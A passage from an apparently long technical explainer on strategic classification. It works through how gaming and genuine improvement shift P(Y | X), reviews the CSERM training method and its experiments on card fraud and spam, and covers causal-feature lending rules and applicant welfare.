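Conditioning on X′ still opens the collider in M → X′ ← X, but the rest of the path, X → Y ← U → Y′, is blocked because the old outcome Y is also a collider and we have not conditioned on it or on anything it affects.

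Independence between X_c and U is a strong assumption, as it is for debt and carefulness in the bank's graph. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar graph for loans, with income as the causal feature and socioeconomic status as a possible hidden variable. But socioeconomic status surely affects income too.

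Lemma 2 also requires people's responses to depend only on X_c. If persistent people are more likely to sign up for the course, the graph has an arrow from U to X′, and the success rate among certificate holders can change even if X_c and U were independent before deployment.

An effect of the old outcome can cause the same problem if it influences who responds. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a degree makes some people more qualified and is independent of their autonomy, an unobserved cause of qualification. The company also uses GitHub activity, which reveals who is qualified among people without a degree. It therefore rejects only unqualified people, who tend to have lower autonomy, and they then get degrees. About 18% of them end up qualified, compared with 55% of the original degree holders. In the graph,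 X′ is now a descendant of the old outcome, so conditioning on X′ opens the collider at Y.

Even when Lemma 2 holds, the old data may help little, because people can move to combinations of features that were rare before, where the developer has few cases from which to estimate the success rate. Horowitz and Rosenfeld see this as a drawback of using causal features, and they use data collected after deployment to reduce it.

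### A course that helps, taken mostly by persistent people

Real courses probably fall between these two cases. Suppose a person's chance of success is 20%, plus 50 percentage points if they are persistent and another 20 points if they have taken the course. Of the 50 original certificate holders, 40 are persistent, compared with 10 of the other 50. The success rates in the old records are then the same as before, 80% for certificate holders and 30% for the others.

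Of the 20 people who now take the course, 4 are persistent and 16 are not. Their average chance of success rises from 30% to 50%. As a result, 50 of the 70 certificate holders succeed (71%), as do 59 of all 100 applicants.

Lemma 3 covers this case, as well as classifiers that use both kinds of feature. It makes no assumption about how the features and U are related:

P(Y′ = y | X′ = x′) = Σ_u P(Y = y | X_c = x′_c, U = u) · ν_f(u; x′) · P(u).

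The only difference from Lemma 2 is the factor ν_f(u; x′), the share of people with U = u among those now at x′ divided by their share of the whole population. Persistent people make up 44 of the 70 certificate holders and half of all applicants, so ν_f is about 1.26 for them and 0.74 for everyone else. If the features and U are independent, ν_f equals 1 for every u, but then X_r carries no information about U and there is no reason to use it.

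Horowitz and Rosenfeld say that ν_f measures the departure from covariate shift, and that covariate shift approximately holds when ν_f is close to 1. This is right if the features and U were nearly independent before deployment, but it can mislead if they weren't. Before deployment, the same ratio was 1.6 for persistent certificate holders and 0.4 for the others. Deployment brought both ratios closer to 1, while the success rate among holders fell from 0.80 to 0.71. If all 50 people without a certificate had taken the course, ν_f would be exactly 1 and the success rate among holders would be 0.65, the same as if everybody were made to take the course. To detect a departure from covariate shift, a developer should compare ν_f with its value before deployment.

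If the classifier also uses X_r, changes in X′_r open another path through U, as in Lemma 1. Estimating success from X′_c alone may not fix this. A candidate with few contributions may take more courses to compensate, so X_r affects X′_c, and the mix of U among people at a given level of X′_c changes.

### A fall in P(Y | X) does not prove gaming

In all three versions of the example, the old records are identical and the same 20 people get a certificate. The company's rule predicts success for certificate holders and failure for everyone else. Accuracy in the table is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is correct.

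| | Success among certificate holders | Success overall | Success among people who started without one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Non-causal | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Causal, independent of U | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Causal, correlated with U | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

In the last row, the success rate among certificate holders fell by 9 points even though the course helped everyone who took it. The rate fell because the new holders were weaker than the existing ones in other ways that affect success. A company that interpreted the drop as proof of gaming might remove the certificate from its classifier, and so stop rewarding a course that works.

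The rate of 0.71 is also compatible with pure gaming. If the course teaches nothing but half of the 20 newcomers would have succeeded anyway, 50 of the 70 certificate holders again succeed. The overall success rate distinguishes the two cases, because it stays at 0.55 under gaming and rises to 0.59 if the course helps. Few employers or banks can make this comparison, since it requires knowing what happened to rejected applicants and works only if nothing else that affects success has changed in the meantime.

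### Does gaming change P(Y | X)?

Several papers describe strategic classification as if gaming did not change P(Y | X). According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, the framework deals with changes in P(X), "while P(Y|X) is assumed to remain stable". König and colleagues credit Horowitz and Rosenfeld with showing that gaming "affects only the marginal distribution P(X)", whereas improvement also changes P(Y | X).

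The lemmas imply nearly the reverse. By Lemma 1, gaming shifts both distributions, and by Lemma 2, changes to causal features that are independent of U shift only P(X). Góis and colleagues summarise the result correctly, saying that causal classifiers face covariate shift and classifiers in general face shifts due to gaming.

In the certificate example, gaming must change P(Y | X). If 70 people held a certificate and both old success rates still applied, the overall success rate would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. But gaming doesn't change anyone's outcome, so the overall rate must still be 0.55, and at least one of the two old rates must have changed. The same argument applies whenever people move, on balance, towards features that used to go with success.

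The statements that seem to contradict this may use P(Y | X) in another sense. After deployment, X could mean people's original features or their current ones. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) calls a response defiant if a person's chance of success still matches their original features, and compliant if it changes to match their new ones. Intermediate cases are mixtures. The newcomers on the course that helps a little succeed half the time, so their response is 40% compliant and 60% defiant, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

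König and colleagues' summary is correct if X means the original features, because gaming does not change the relation between those features and success, while improvement does. People who started without a certificate still succeed 30% of the time under gaming, but they succeed 50% of the time under improvement if the course accounts for the whole difference.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* probably refers to the mechanism, since it describes a change in P(Y | X) as a change in the "true underlying 'concept' determining outcomes". In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's graph, that concept is h\*. Neither gaming nor improvement alters h\*, though improvement gives it a different input. Strategic classification leaves the concept stable in this sense, while a bank that raises someone's interest rate changes how their outcome comes about.

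A deployed classifier sees only the new features, so the relation that matters for its accuracy is P(Y′ | X′). The graph therefore supports the view that gaming shifts P(Y | X), as do König and colleagues' own results. They warn that if many applicants use tools that generate daily GitHub commits, a retrained model will learn that GitHub activity is no longer associated with programming ability. They also prove, under either of two assumptions about the unobserved causes, that when people change effects of the outcome, P(Y | X) shifts for some of the feature values that the original model accepted.

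The confusion may have started with descriptions that were correct but incomplete. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, write that strategic behaviour makes the input distribution in use differ from the one in training. But their method also handles the change in P(Y | X), because it trains the classifier on each person's modified features paired with their original outcome. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) still classes strategic classification as an input shift and contrasts it with cases where P(Y | X) also changes.

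Other papers get covariate shift by changing the assumption about outcomes. In *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) consider it natural to assume that P(Y | X) stays the same when people respond to a classifier. They acknowledge that this differs from the original model of strategic classification, in which outcomes never change. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) likewise allows that new features may reflect real changes in qualification.

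This assumption is more plausible in some cases than in others. Chen and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who spends $20,000 of savings to halve a debt of $40,000, because the classifier penalises debt more than it rewards savings. This leaves the applicant's net wealth unchanged. Under covariate shift, such applicants would have to repay as often as people who had a small debt and no savings all along, but the applicants may well be better or worse than those people at managing money.

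A developer who believes that gaming shifts only P(X) might reweight the old data to match the new share of certificate holders. The estimated success rate for holders would then stay at 80%, when the true rate is 66%.

### Non-causal features that people cannot change

A feature becomes a collider on a path from M only if deployment can change it, so Lemma 1 is not a reason to drop every non-causal feature. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, work out which features a developer can safely keep. Their graph has a node E with arrows to the features that people can change directly. A set of features is safe if Y is independent of E given that set, the condition the deployment-node test checks on a graph.

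The direct causes of Y always meet this condition in the basic model, which has no hidden common causes and no arrow from E to Y. People can then cause only covariate shift. If Y is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, the average squared error of the best predictor based on those causes doesn't change.

A larger set, the stable blanket, also meets the condition. It adds the direct effects of Y that people can change only by changing Y itself or its causes, along with any other direct causes of those effects. For example, an employer could use a surprise programming test at the interview. The result is an effect of skill rather than a cause, but it remains good evidence if candidates can raise it only by becoming more skilled.

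Kühne and colleagues prove that a predictor based on the stable blanket has an average loss no higher than one based on the direct causes alone if people maximise their score minus a cost, or if they try to make the predictor as inaccurate as possible. If people have other motives, the predictor based on direct causes can have the lower loss. In simulations, a predictor that used every feature did well when people could change little, but its error rose sharply when they could change more.

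They also tested this on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and several sensors. The task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome computed from the first infrared sensor, while an opponent could interfere with the infrared and visible-light sensors at the third position. In the graph they first considered, only the light source's colour settings belonged to the stable blanket. But the data contradicted that graph, since the sensors' readings were correlated even with the colour settings held fixed, perhaps because background light affected them all.

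When the graph includes this hidden variable, the stable blanket also includes the sensors at the second position. These sensors don't affect the outcome, but they carry information about the background light, and the opponent can't influence them. A classifier that used them along with the colour settings had a lower error than one that used only the colour settings. The classifier that used every sensor did worst when the opponent had many options.

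All of this requires the developer to know whether a feature is causal and whether people can change it. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that people often can't set a recorded feature directly. They change it through unrecorded factors, only some of which affect the outcome, so it can be meaningless to call the recorded feature causal or non-causal.

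The certificate could easily be such a feature. Suppose that 8 of the 20 newcomers study for it and then succeed 80% of the time, while the other 12 memorise leaked answers and succeed 30% of the time, as before. On average, 10 of the 20 succeed. The success rate is then 0.71 among certificate holders and 0.59 overall, the same as for a course that helps everyone a little. A causal graph can include separate nodes for studying and memorising, but the company's records contain only the certificate.

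## Training spam and card-fraud classifiers with the graph

Horowitz and Rosenfeld also use their graph to train classifiers. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the old data. An existing strategic version, SERM, accounts for how people will change their features but assumes that their outcomes stay the same. Their method, CSERM, also accounts for changes in outcomes.

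A developer can't know in advance how many errors a classifier f will make after deployment, because nobody has responded to f yet. The new outcome, h\*(X′_c, U), also depends on a labelling function h\* and hidden causes U that the developer doesn't know.

### From the graph to a training method

To tell genuine users from spammers, a social network using CSERM starts with clean data, meaning records of X_c, X_r and Y from before anyone responded to a classifier. CSERM learns an estimate ĥ of the labelling function from these records. Because U is unobserved, ĥ uses the non-causal features X_r in its place, which works to the extent that X_r carries information about U.

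This estimate can be wrong if the causal features are also correlated with U. In the example of the course taken mostly by persistent people, ĥ would predict an 80% success rate for the newcomers instead of 50%, unless X_r contained good evidence of persistence.

The second step predicts how people will change their features once f is deployed. The classifier is linear, and in the experiments moving a distance d lowers a user's payoff by αd². Acceptance is again worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected user moves straight to the nearest point on the decision boundary if it is closer than √(2/α), and otherwise stays put. The training procedure accounts for these moves as it adjusts f.

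CSERM then predicts the new labels. Users who stay keep their old label. For users who move, it computes ĥ(X′_c, X_r) from their new causal features and old non-causal ones. It uses the new X_c because X_c has an arrow to the outcome. U hasn't changed, and X_r was evidence about U only before people had a reason to alter it, so CSERM uses the old X_r. A spammer who copies only the non-causal features of genuine users gets the same predicted label as before.

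After the network deploys f, it collects "dirty" records of X′_c, X′_r and Y′. These are useful because they show what happens at values of X_c that used to be rare. But retraining ĥ requires the original X_r, which some users have changed. CSERM reconstructs it with a density model, an estimate of how common each combination of features was in the clean data. Anyone who moved to a given point on the boundary must have started on a particular line segment that ends there. CSERM averages the values of X_r along that segment, giving more weight to common starting points. Suppose a user with X′_r = 3 could have started at 1 or 3, and starting at 1 was three times as common. The reconstructed value is then (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/4 = 1.5.

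The last step is optional. The network learns only about regions that past classifiers have drawn people to, so ĥ may stay unreliable elsewhere. The developer can therefore add a penalty to the training objective, equal to λ times the average log density of the data at (X′_c, X_r), which favours classifiers that draw people towards sparsely observed regions. In the main version, λ starts at 1 and shrinks by 60% each round, so the penalty matters mostly in the first few rounds.

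In one synthetic test, no straight line could separate the positive cases from the negative ones. ERM and SERM both got 50% accuracy, and CSERM without the penalty couldn't improve by collecting more data. With the penalty, CSERM reached 100% because it found a region where one of the negative clusters would become positive and moved that cluster there. In a real deployment, the people who move would bear the burden of this exploration.

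### Real features, simulated users

Horowitz and Rosenfeld then used two public data sets. One contains purchases that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013. Only 492 of the 284,807 purchases were fraudulent, so they generated more frauds with a density model to balance the sample. The other describes 7,076 users of a social network, some of them spammers.

The researchers chose the graph themselves instead of deriving it from the data. For card fraud, they chose six features as X_c and sixteen as the hidden features U, and made X_r by mixing six of the hidden features. For spam, they chose three as X_c and twelve as U, and mixed two of the hidden ones. They fitted a labelling function to the original labels and treated it as the true h\*, so they could look up the outcome for anyone whose features changed. This function generated all the labels in the experiments, including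 those from before deployment.

CSERM started with 1,000 clean records and got 200 dirty ones in each of ten rounds, while ERM and SERM had 3,000 clean records from the start. The simulated users always made their best response, and α was set so that about half of them moved in the first round. The table gives averages over 15 random splits of the data. "Good outcomes" is the percentage-point change in the share of cases that are truly legitimate. Welfare is the average value of the decision to users (1 for acceptance, −1 for rejection) minus what they spent on moving.

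| | Card fraud: accuracy | Good outcomes | Welfare | Spam: accuracy | Good outcomes | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.7% | +0.3 | 0.25 | 75.4% | +0.4 | 0.23 |
| SERM | 78.4% | +0.8 | −0.16 | 84.0% | −7.2 | −0.17 |
| CSERM | 86.6% | +10.2 | −0.48 | 92.4% | +2.4 | −0.21 |
| CSERM with exploration | 87.8% | +12.2 | −0.65 | 92.7% | +3.1 | −0.23 |

When nobody responded to the classifier, ordinary training gave 77.5% accuracy on card fraud and 91.2% on spam. CSERM was more accurate than this even when people did respond, because its classifiers change the outcomes they have to predict. The card-fraud labels are noisy near the boundary of h\*, so good and bad cases are mixed there. CSERM draws many of these cases out to where outcomes are more often good. Góis and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, a sufficiently demanding classifier that uses only causal features makes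 no errors. Among other conditions, this requires that U can flip the outcome only within a bounded region of those features and that everyone has the means to leave that region.

An improvement on card fraud is hard to interpret in practical terms. In the simulation, a fraudulent purchase becomes legitimate when its causal features change enough, but a real purchase on a stolen card is fraudulent whatever the thief buys. The features are also mostly principal components, which are combinations of the original variables, so the choice of which ones cause fraud was arbitrary. The experiment tests whether CSERM can exploit a causal effect that exists in the data, but it isn't evidence of how fraudsters behave.

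CSERM was more accurate than ERM but left users worse off on average. On card fraud, 59% of users moved under CSERM, compared with 20% under ERM, and average welfare fell from 0.25 to −0.48. Nobody who moved would have been better off staying rejected, but CSERM's objective ignores the burden of changing, so it can require burdensome changes. The exploration penalty lowered welfare further. However, this measure of welfare doesn't count the benefit of a better outcome, which would matter a lot to someone who became able to repay a loan. Góis and colleagues argue that people may feel worse off under a classifier that anticipates their responses if they look only at short-term utility, yet be better off once they count the long-term consequences of gaming.

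### The spam trap

In their spam experiment, Horowitz and Rosenfeld make one causal feature improve a user's true outcome up to a threshold and worsen it beyond that. Posting might work like this if a few posts a week are a sign of a genuine user and hundreds are a sign of spam. Once the rescaled feature exceeds 0.05, they subtract 20 times the excess from the score that determines the label. This changes the labels of only about 5% of the original users, so higher values of the feature still look better within the observed range.

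SERM relied on this feature and drew people past the threshold, turning 7.2% of all users from good to bad. SERM assumes that labels never change, so its estimated accuracy of 91.2% didn't account for this shift. Its true accuracy was 84.0%. Under CSERM, only 0.1% of users went from good to bad. CSERM's accuracy on spam rose by about 6 points after the first round, so most of its lead over SERM probably came from the dirty data. CSERM also overestimated its accuracy, at 97.1% when the true figure was 92.4%.

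A causal graph doesn't show whether a feature's effect on the outcome is helpful or harmful, because the arrow between them is the same in both cases. The developer has to learn the shape of the effect from data.

CSERM's advantage over SERM also depends on how easily people can move. When moving was four times as hard, the advantage shrank from 8.2 points to 0.7 on card fraud, and from 8.4 to 0.2 on spam. The exploration penalty has a less certain benefit. It added 1.2 points on card fraud but only 0.3 on spam, which is less than the standard error. On card fraud, CSERM with exploration also beat a version of CSERM given the exact h\* and U (87.0%), so a difference of about a point may reflect the details of training more than the information the method has.

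### Mistaking one kind of feature for another

CSERM needs the developer to specify which features are causal. To test how much mistakes matter, Horowitz and Rosenfeld mislabelled randomly chosen sets of features. Accuracy fell slowly as they mislabelled more. With every feature mislabelled, CSERM did about as well as SERM on card fraud and still outperformed it on spam. Accuracy fell quickly when they discarded the same features instead.

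A feature wrongly marked as causal or non-causal still helps because both f and ĥ take it as an input. The mistake affects only whether ĥ uses the feature's old or new value when predicting the label of someone who changed their features. If the developer marks a causal feature as non-causal, CSERM misses a real change in outcomes, as SERM always does. The opposite mistake makes CSERM predict an improvement from gaming.

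This suggests that a developer who is unsure how to label a feature should keep it and guess. Another result supports this, since a classifier that used only causal features, retrained on all the data so far, reached just 63.6% on card fraud and 79.1% on spam. But the test covers only one kind of error in the graph, mislabelled features. In every version, U stayed fixed and people changed their features exactly as CSERM predicted. If people also changed something in U, or if the decision affected the outcome directly, ĥ could be wrong even with every feature labelled correctly.

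### What simulated responses can show

The simulations show that CSERM can find and use causal effects when its assumptions about people hold. They don't test those assumptions, because the simulated users follow the same response rule that CSERM uses to predict them. In the card-fraud simulation, ĥ was also a small neural network similar in form to the one that generated the labels, which probably made the labels easier to learn.

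Choices like these can determine which method looks best. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate causal machine learning, describes an earlier study that changed only the outcome functions in a popular benchmark and kept the people's features the same. Such seemingly minor changes could reverse the ranking of the methods.

Real people may not make best responses. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misjudge how much weight a classifier gives each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. The paper's user studies support the existence of such biases. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who dislike losses, overestimate small chances and judge their own position only roughly. On six data sets, classifiers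 trained for rational users lost 5 to 9 percentage points of accuracy when tested on these users instead. On spam, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 78.4%.

Those classifiers assumed fixed outcomes. CSERM might be affected more, since every step after the first uses the predicted moves. For example, if a user overshoots the boundary, CSERM would treat them as someone who never moved and their altered X′_r as the original.

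The best evidence from real behaviour comes from a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that recorded how participants used their phones. They first paid participants to change single behaviours, such as the number of calls they received, to estimate how hard each one was to change. They then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, say, high earners. Some participants faced a standard prediction rule, and others faced one that anticipated manipulation. Some people in each group saw the details of their rule.

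When participants could see the rule, the typical error in payments was $4.64 for the standard rule and $4.13 for the robust one. Anticipating responses therefore reduced the error by $0.51, much less than the $3.76 reduction that the model of behaviour had predicted (from $7.78 to $4.02). When participants couldn't see the rule, only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded. Simulations in which everyone knows the classifier and responds perfectly may therefore exaggerate both the damage to ordinary classifiers and the benefit of strategic ones.

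The Kenyan study tests only what CSERM shares with SERM. Using a phone differently doesn't change a person's income, and in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues note that their model leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome. No one seems to have tested CSERM itself on real people yet. Such a test would need features that can change the outcome, and it would need everyone's outcomes after each round, including those of the people the classifier rejected.

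Newer methods still rely on simulated responses. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) combines real data with simulated users, and Góis and colleagues use synthetic data. The closest to a successor is the linear method from Shrivastava and colleagues, which needs no list of causal features. It had a lower error than SERM on four of five data sets, including 6.4% versus 19.5% on US census income data, but they did not compare it with CSERM. They also generated the new labels from the fixed P(Y | X) that the method assumes, so their results can't show how well it would work if some of the changes were gaming.

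## Loan applicants with a hidden common cause

In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's experiments, a classifier that used only causal features was less accurate than CSERM on both card fraud and spam. Góis and colleagues ask when a lender should use only causal features anyway. In their graph, income is a causal feature. Education is a non-causal one, which predicts repayment only because an unobserved variable, socioeconomic status, affects both:

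income → repayment ← status → education

An applicant values a loan at δ, so they will spend up to δ on changing their features to get one. Góis and colleagues call δ the applicant's budget and assume that every applicant makes a best response to the lender's rule.

### A bar high enough for everyone

Suppose first that income and status fully determine repayment. Let x be income on a scale that can go below zero, and let status u be 1 for people from a well-off background and 0 for everyone else. A person repays if x + u is at least 1. People with x of at least 1 always repay, and people with x below 0 never do. Between 0 and 1, repayment depends on u, which the lender can't see. Góis and colleagues call this range the ambiguous region.

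Now suppose the lender approves anyone with x of at least 1, and applicants pay 1 for each unit of extra income. If their budget is at least 1, everyone in the ambiguous region raises their income to 1, and they all repay. Some applicants who started below 0 may also reach 1, and they repay too. The rest of that group stay where they are and the lender correctly refuses them, so the rule makes no errors.

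With a budget of 0.6, people who start below 0.4 can't reach the bar. The rule then wrongly refuses those between 0 and 0.4 with u = 1, who would have repaid. It still never approves anyone who defaults.

A rule that also uses education can look better on old data but do worse once deployed. Suppose that each past applicant's education score s equaled their background u, so the rule x + s ≥ 1 made no errors on past loans. A new applicant with income x = 0.4 and s = u = 0 needs another 0.6 to pass. If applicants make the smallest change that lets them pass, measured by the straight-line distance between old and new features, this applicant raises income and education by 0.3 each, a distance of 0.42. More education doesn't change the applicant's background, so x + u is only 0.7 and the applicant defaults. Under the rule that uses only income, the applicant would have raised x by 0.6 and repaid.

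Theorem 4.6 generalises this example to several causal features. It assumes that the causal features and U determine repayment through a continuous score, with no randomness, and that raising a causal feature never lowers the score (or, for some features, never raises it). Everyone in the ambiguous region must also be able to reach, by a change of limited size, a point where people repay whatever their U. The cost of a change must be a standard measure of distance. The max-gap is then the farthest that anyone in the region has to move to reach such a point. If the budget is at least the max-gap, some classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors.

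The same classifier still makes no errors if the budget grows, which is useful because a lender rarely knows how badly people want a loan. Overestimating the budget is riskier, because a lender that sets its threshold for a budget of 1 will refuse good borrowers if the real budget is 0.6. This could easily happen, since the phone users in the Kenyan experiment did much less damage to an ordinary prediction rule than the model of their behaviour had predicted.

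A causal classifier can also be the best choice when the budget is below the max-gap. In an example from Góis and colleagues, income x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, half of all applicants have u = 1, and applicants repay if x + 0.5u is at least 0. Education is also spread evenly, over a higher range for applicants with u = 1. The max-gap is 0.5, but in a grid search, no linear rule beat the income-only bar at x = 0 once the budget exceeded ⅓. At a budget of ⅓, that bar still wrongly refuses about 4% of applicants. With a somewhat smaller budget, the best linear rule uses education.

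The theorem's most demanding assumption is probably that the ambiguous region has an upper limit. An illness or a divorce can lead to default at almost any income, so there may be no threshold high enough to lie above that region.

### When repayment is partly random

For that reason, Góis and colleagues also analyse a version in which income and status determine only the probability of repayment. They measure a predictor by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that it gave to what actually happened. The predictor is the best one for the old data, and they split its loss after people adapt into three parts:

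- **Missing information** is the loss that even the best predictor for the new data would have because it can't see U.
- **Transfer error** is the extra loss from using the predictor fitted to the old data instead of that best one.
- **Entropy** is the randomness that would remain even if the lender knew both income and status.

An income-only predictor has no transfer error. Deployment causes only covariate shift in this graph, so the old predictor is still the best one that uses only income. However, it leaves out education and so loses some information about status.

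A predictor that uses every feature loses less information but can have an unlimited transfer error. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 99%. Applicants who adapt their features stop as soon as they qualify, so the predictor gives all of them a 99% chance. If only 60% of them repay, and their features don't distinguish those who repay from those who don't, the transfer error is 1.18 per person, using natural logarithms. With a threshold of 99.9% it is 2.09, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%.

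This contrast is less dramatic than it sounds because cross-entropy puts no limit on the loss from a confident mistake, while a lender that counts wrong decisions can count at most one per applicant. The guarantee that the income-only predictor's loss can't exceed 0.69 is also modest, since a predictor that gave everyone a 50% chance would meet it too.

The trade-off comes from an earlier paper on prediction in a changed environment, *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017). Its hypothetical example has three blood-cell measurements in mice, with the graph X₁ → X₂ → X₃, and a drug that acts directly on X₁ and X₃. In untreated mice, X₃ is the better predictor of X₂. In treated mice, predictions from X₃ can be arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data, while predictions from X₁ remain valid. For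 the lender, deploying the model corresponds to giving the drug. However, Magliacane and colleagues assume that the drug has no direct effect on X₂, just as Góis and colleagues leave out loans whose terms change repayment.

### If income depends on background

The zero transfer error depends on income and status being independent before people adapt. They are independent in the graph because repayment is a collider on the only path between them. In reality, people from well-off families tend to earn more, so applicants who raise their income to a given level will repay less often than the people already there, like the less persistent people who took the programming course. The income-only predictor will then have a nonzero transfer error too.

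Theorem 4.6 holds whether or not income and status are independent, because the bar is high enough for every value of u. But a correlation between them can stop the lender from finding the right bar. In the first example, suppose every past borrower with an income between 0.5 and 1 had u = 1. All of them repaid, so a bar of 0.5 looks safe from the records. Once the lender adopts it, people with u = 0 raise their income to 0.5 and default.

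Income is also a causal feature only if applicants really earn it. Someone who overstates their income on the form gets the same approval without becoming any more able to repay. The graph therefore needs separate nodes for actual and reported income, with an arrow to repayment only from actual income. Unlike a false report, a real rise in income should also affect other variables that depend on income. *Disentangling Misreporting from Genuine Adaptation in Strategic Settings* uses this difference to estimate how much people misreport on average. Góis and colleagues don't model false reports, which may well be easier for applicants than earning more.

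### Do applicants gain when the lender anticipates them?

The earlier answer was that they lose. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, assume that people can change their features but not their outcomes. They define the social burden of a classifier f as

B(f) = E[ the lowest cost of getting accepted by f | Y = 1 ],

the average cost that people who would repay must pay to get a loan.

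Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, who can change their features to look more likely to repay at a cost of 0.4 per 10 percentage points. If nobody adapted, the most accurate rule would approve everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Because people do adapt, the lender does best with a bar of 75%, the highest that someone who starts at 50% can reach without spending more than the loan is worth. An applicant who starts at 70% now has to spend 0.2 to be approved, even though they would have qualified under the 50% rule without changing anything.

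Milli and colleagues prove that the burden never falls as the bar rises, and that any rule more accurate than the 50% bar imposes a higher burden. This holds for all outcome-monotonic costs, under which only a move towards a better expected outcome costs anything. The researchers suggest that lenders should often choose a bar between the two extremes.

The burden can also fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When Milli and colleagues assumed a fixed cost for each extra point, raising the score needed for a loan widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The gap grew faster when they also assumed that each point cost Black applicants more.

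Góis and colleagues change two things. Income now affects repayment, and a loan that ends in default costs the borrower δ₂ later on, for example when they lose their home. They compare a lender that ignores adaptation with one that anticipates it. If δ₂ is zero, applicants still lose from being anticipated, because fewer of them get loans and those who adapt have to spend more. (The proof assumes that the lender can choose from a flexible enough set of rules and that some applicants start at the very edge of what their budget allows.)

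If δ₂ is large enough, applicants gain on average. The condition is

δ₂ > [C + δ(a + b)] / (b + c).

C is the average increase in the effort applicants put into adapting. a is the share of all applicants who would have repaid under the first rule but now get no loan, b is the share who would have defaulted and now get no loan, and c is the share who would have defaulted but now raise their income enough to repay. The numerator is what applicants lose in effort and loans, and the denominator is the share who avoid a default.

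In the example with incomes between −1 and 1, each applicant can change income and education by at most 0.5 in total. The lender that ignores adaptation gives education about a fifth of the weight it gives income, and the lender that anticipates adaptation uses only income. Before anyone adapts, 62.5% of applicants would repay.

| | Lender ignores adaptation | Lender anticipates it |
|---|---|---|
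| Get a loan | 87% | 75% |
| Get a loan and default | 16% | 0% |
| Get a loan and repay | 71% | 75% |
| Average net benefit if δ₂ = 0 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Góis and colleagues calculate that applicants prefer the second lender if δ₂ exceeds a threshold of at most 0.43. Their calculation of the average cost of adapting subtracts an area where it should subtract a probability, and correcting this lowers the threshold to about 0.39. Both thresholds are below 0.5, the value of a loan, so applicants can gain on average even when each person who gets a bad loan is still slightly better off than if the lender had refused.

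Nobody in this example changes their education, because raising income is always the easier way to pass. Most of the defaults under the first rule come from people who raised their income to a threshold that was too low for them. Góis and colleagues count this as gaming, although it really changes a causal feature.

Some applicants are also worse off under the second lender, which the average doesn't show. About 10% of applicants go from defaulting to repaying under the second lender. But another 6% would have raised their income enough to repay under the first, and they now get no loan because they can't meet the higher bar. The second lender's zero errors don't reflect this loss, because these people never raise their income under it and would default if they got a loan.

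The social cost that Milli and colleagues found also remains. Their measure of burden covers only people who would repay without changing anything, and in this example it rises about sevenfold, from 0.007 to 0.05. Nearly all of the burden falls on people with modest incomes and well-off backgrounds, who must now earn more to show that they can repay. Applicants as a whole can still gain because other people avoid defaults.

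Milli and colleagues anticipated both changes. They wrote that the burden might be acceptable if a classifier helped other people to improve, and their measure excludes people who would default, partly because a loan can harm them. A lender can also choose a rule for its benefit to applicants as well as its accuracy. *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) includes accuracy, improvement and the welfare of the people judged as separate objectives.

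### Simulated budgets and real incomes

Góis and colleagues tested their results mainly on synthetic applicants with one causal feature, one non-causal feature and a hidden yes-or-no variable. They tried a grid of linear classifiers, let the applicants respond to each one, and kept the classifier with the fewest errors. As the budget grew, the best classifier gave less weight to the non-causal feature, and eventually none.

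They then chose classifiers for one budget and tested them on applicants with a larger one. The larger budget made the classifier that used both features less accurate, but not the causal one, which made no errors if the budget used to choose it was at least the max-gap.

For the version with random outcomes, Góis and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to data from before applicants adapted. When the non-causal feature was much easier to change than the causal one, the classifier that used both features had a much higher loss than the classifier that used only the causal feature. When the causal feature was much easier to change, the classifier that used both had a slightly lower loss. A large budget wasn't always enough to produce a large transfer error, and they saw one only when they made gaming easy.

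In the welfare simulations, applicants again gained only when δ₂ was large enough. The pattern was more complicated when the lender valued a repaid loan more than a correct refusal, as most banks presumably do. A lender that valued repaid loans much more chose the same rule whether or not it anticipated adaptation, so anticipating it neither helped nor harmed applicants.

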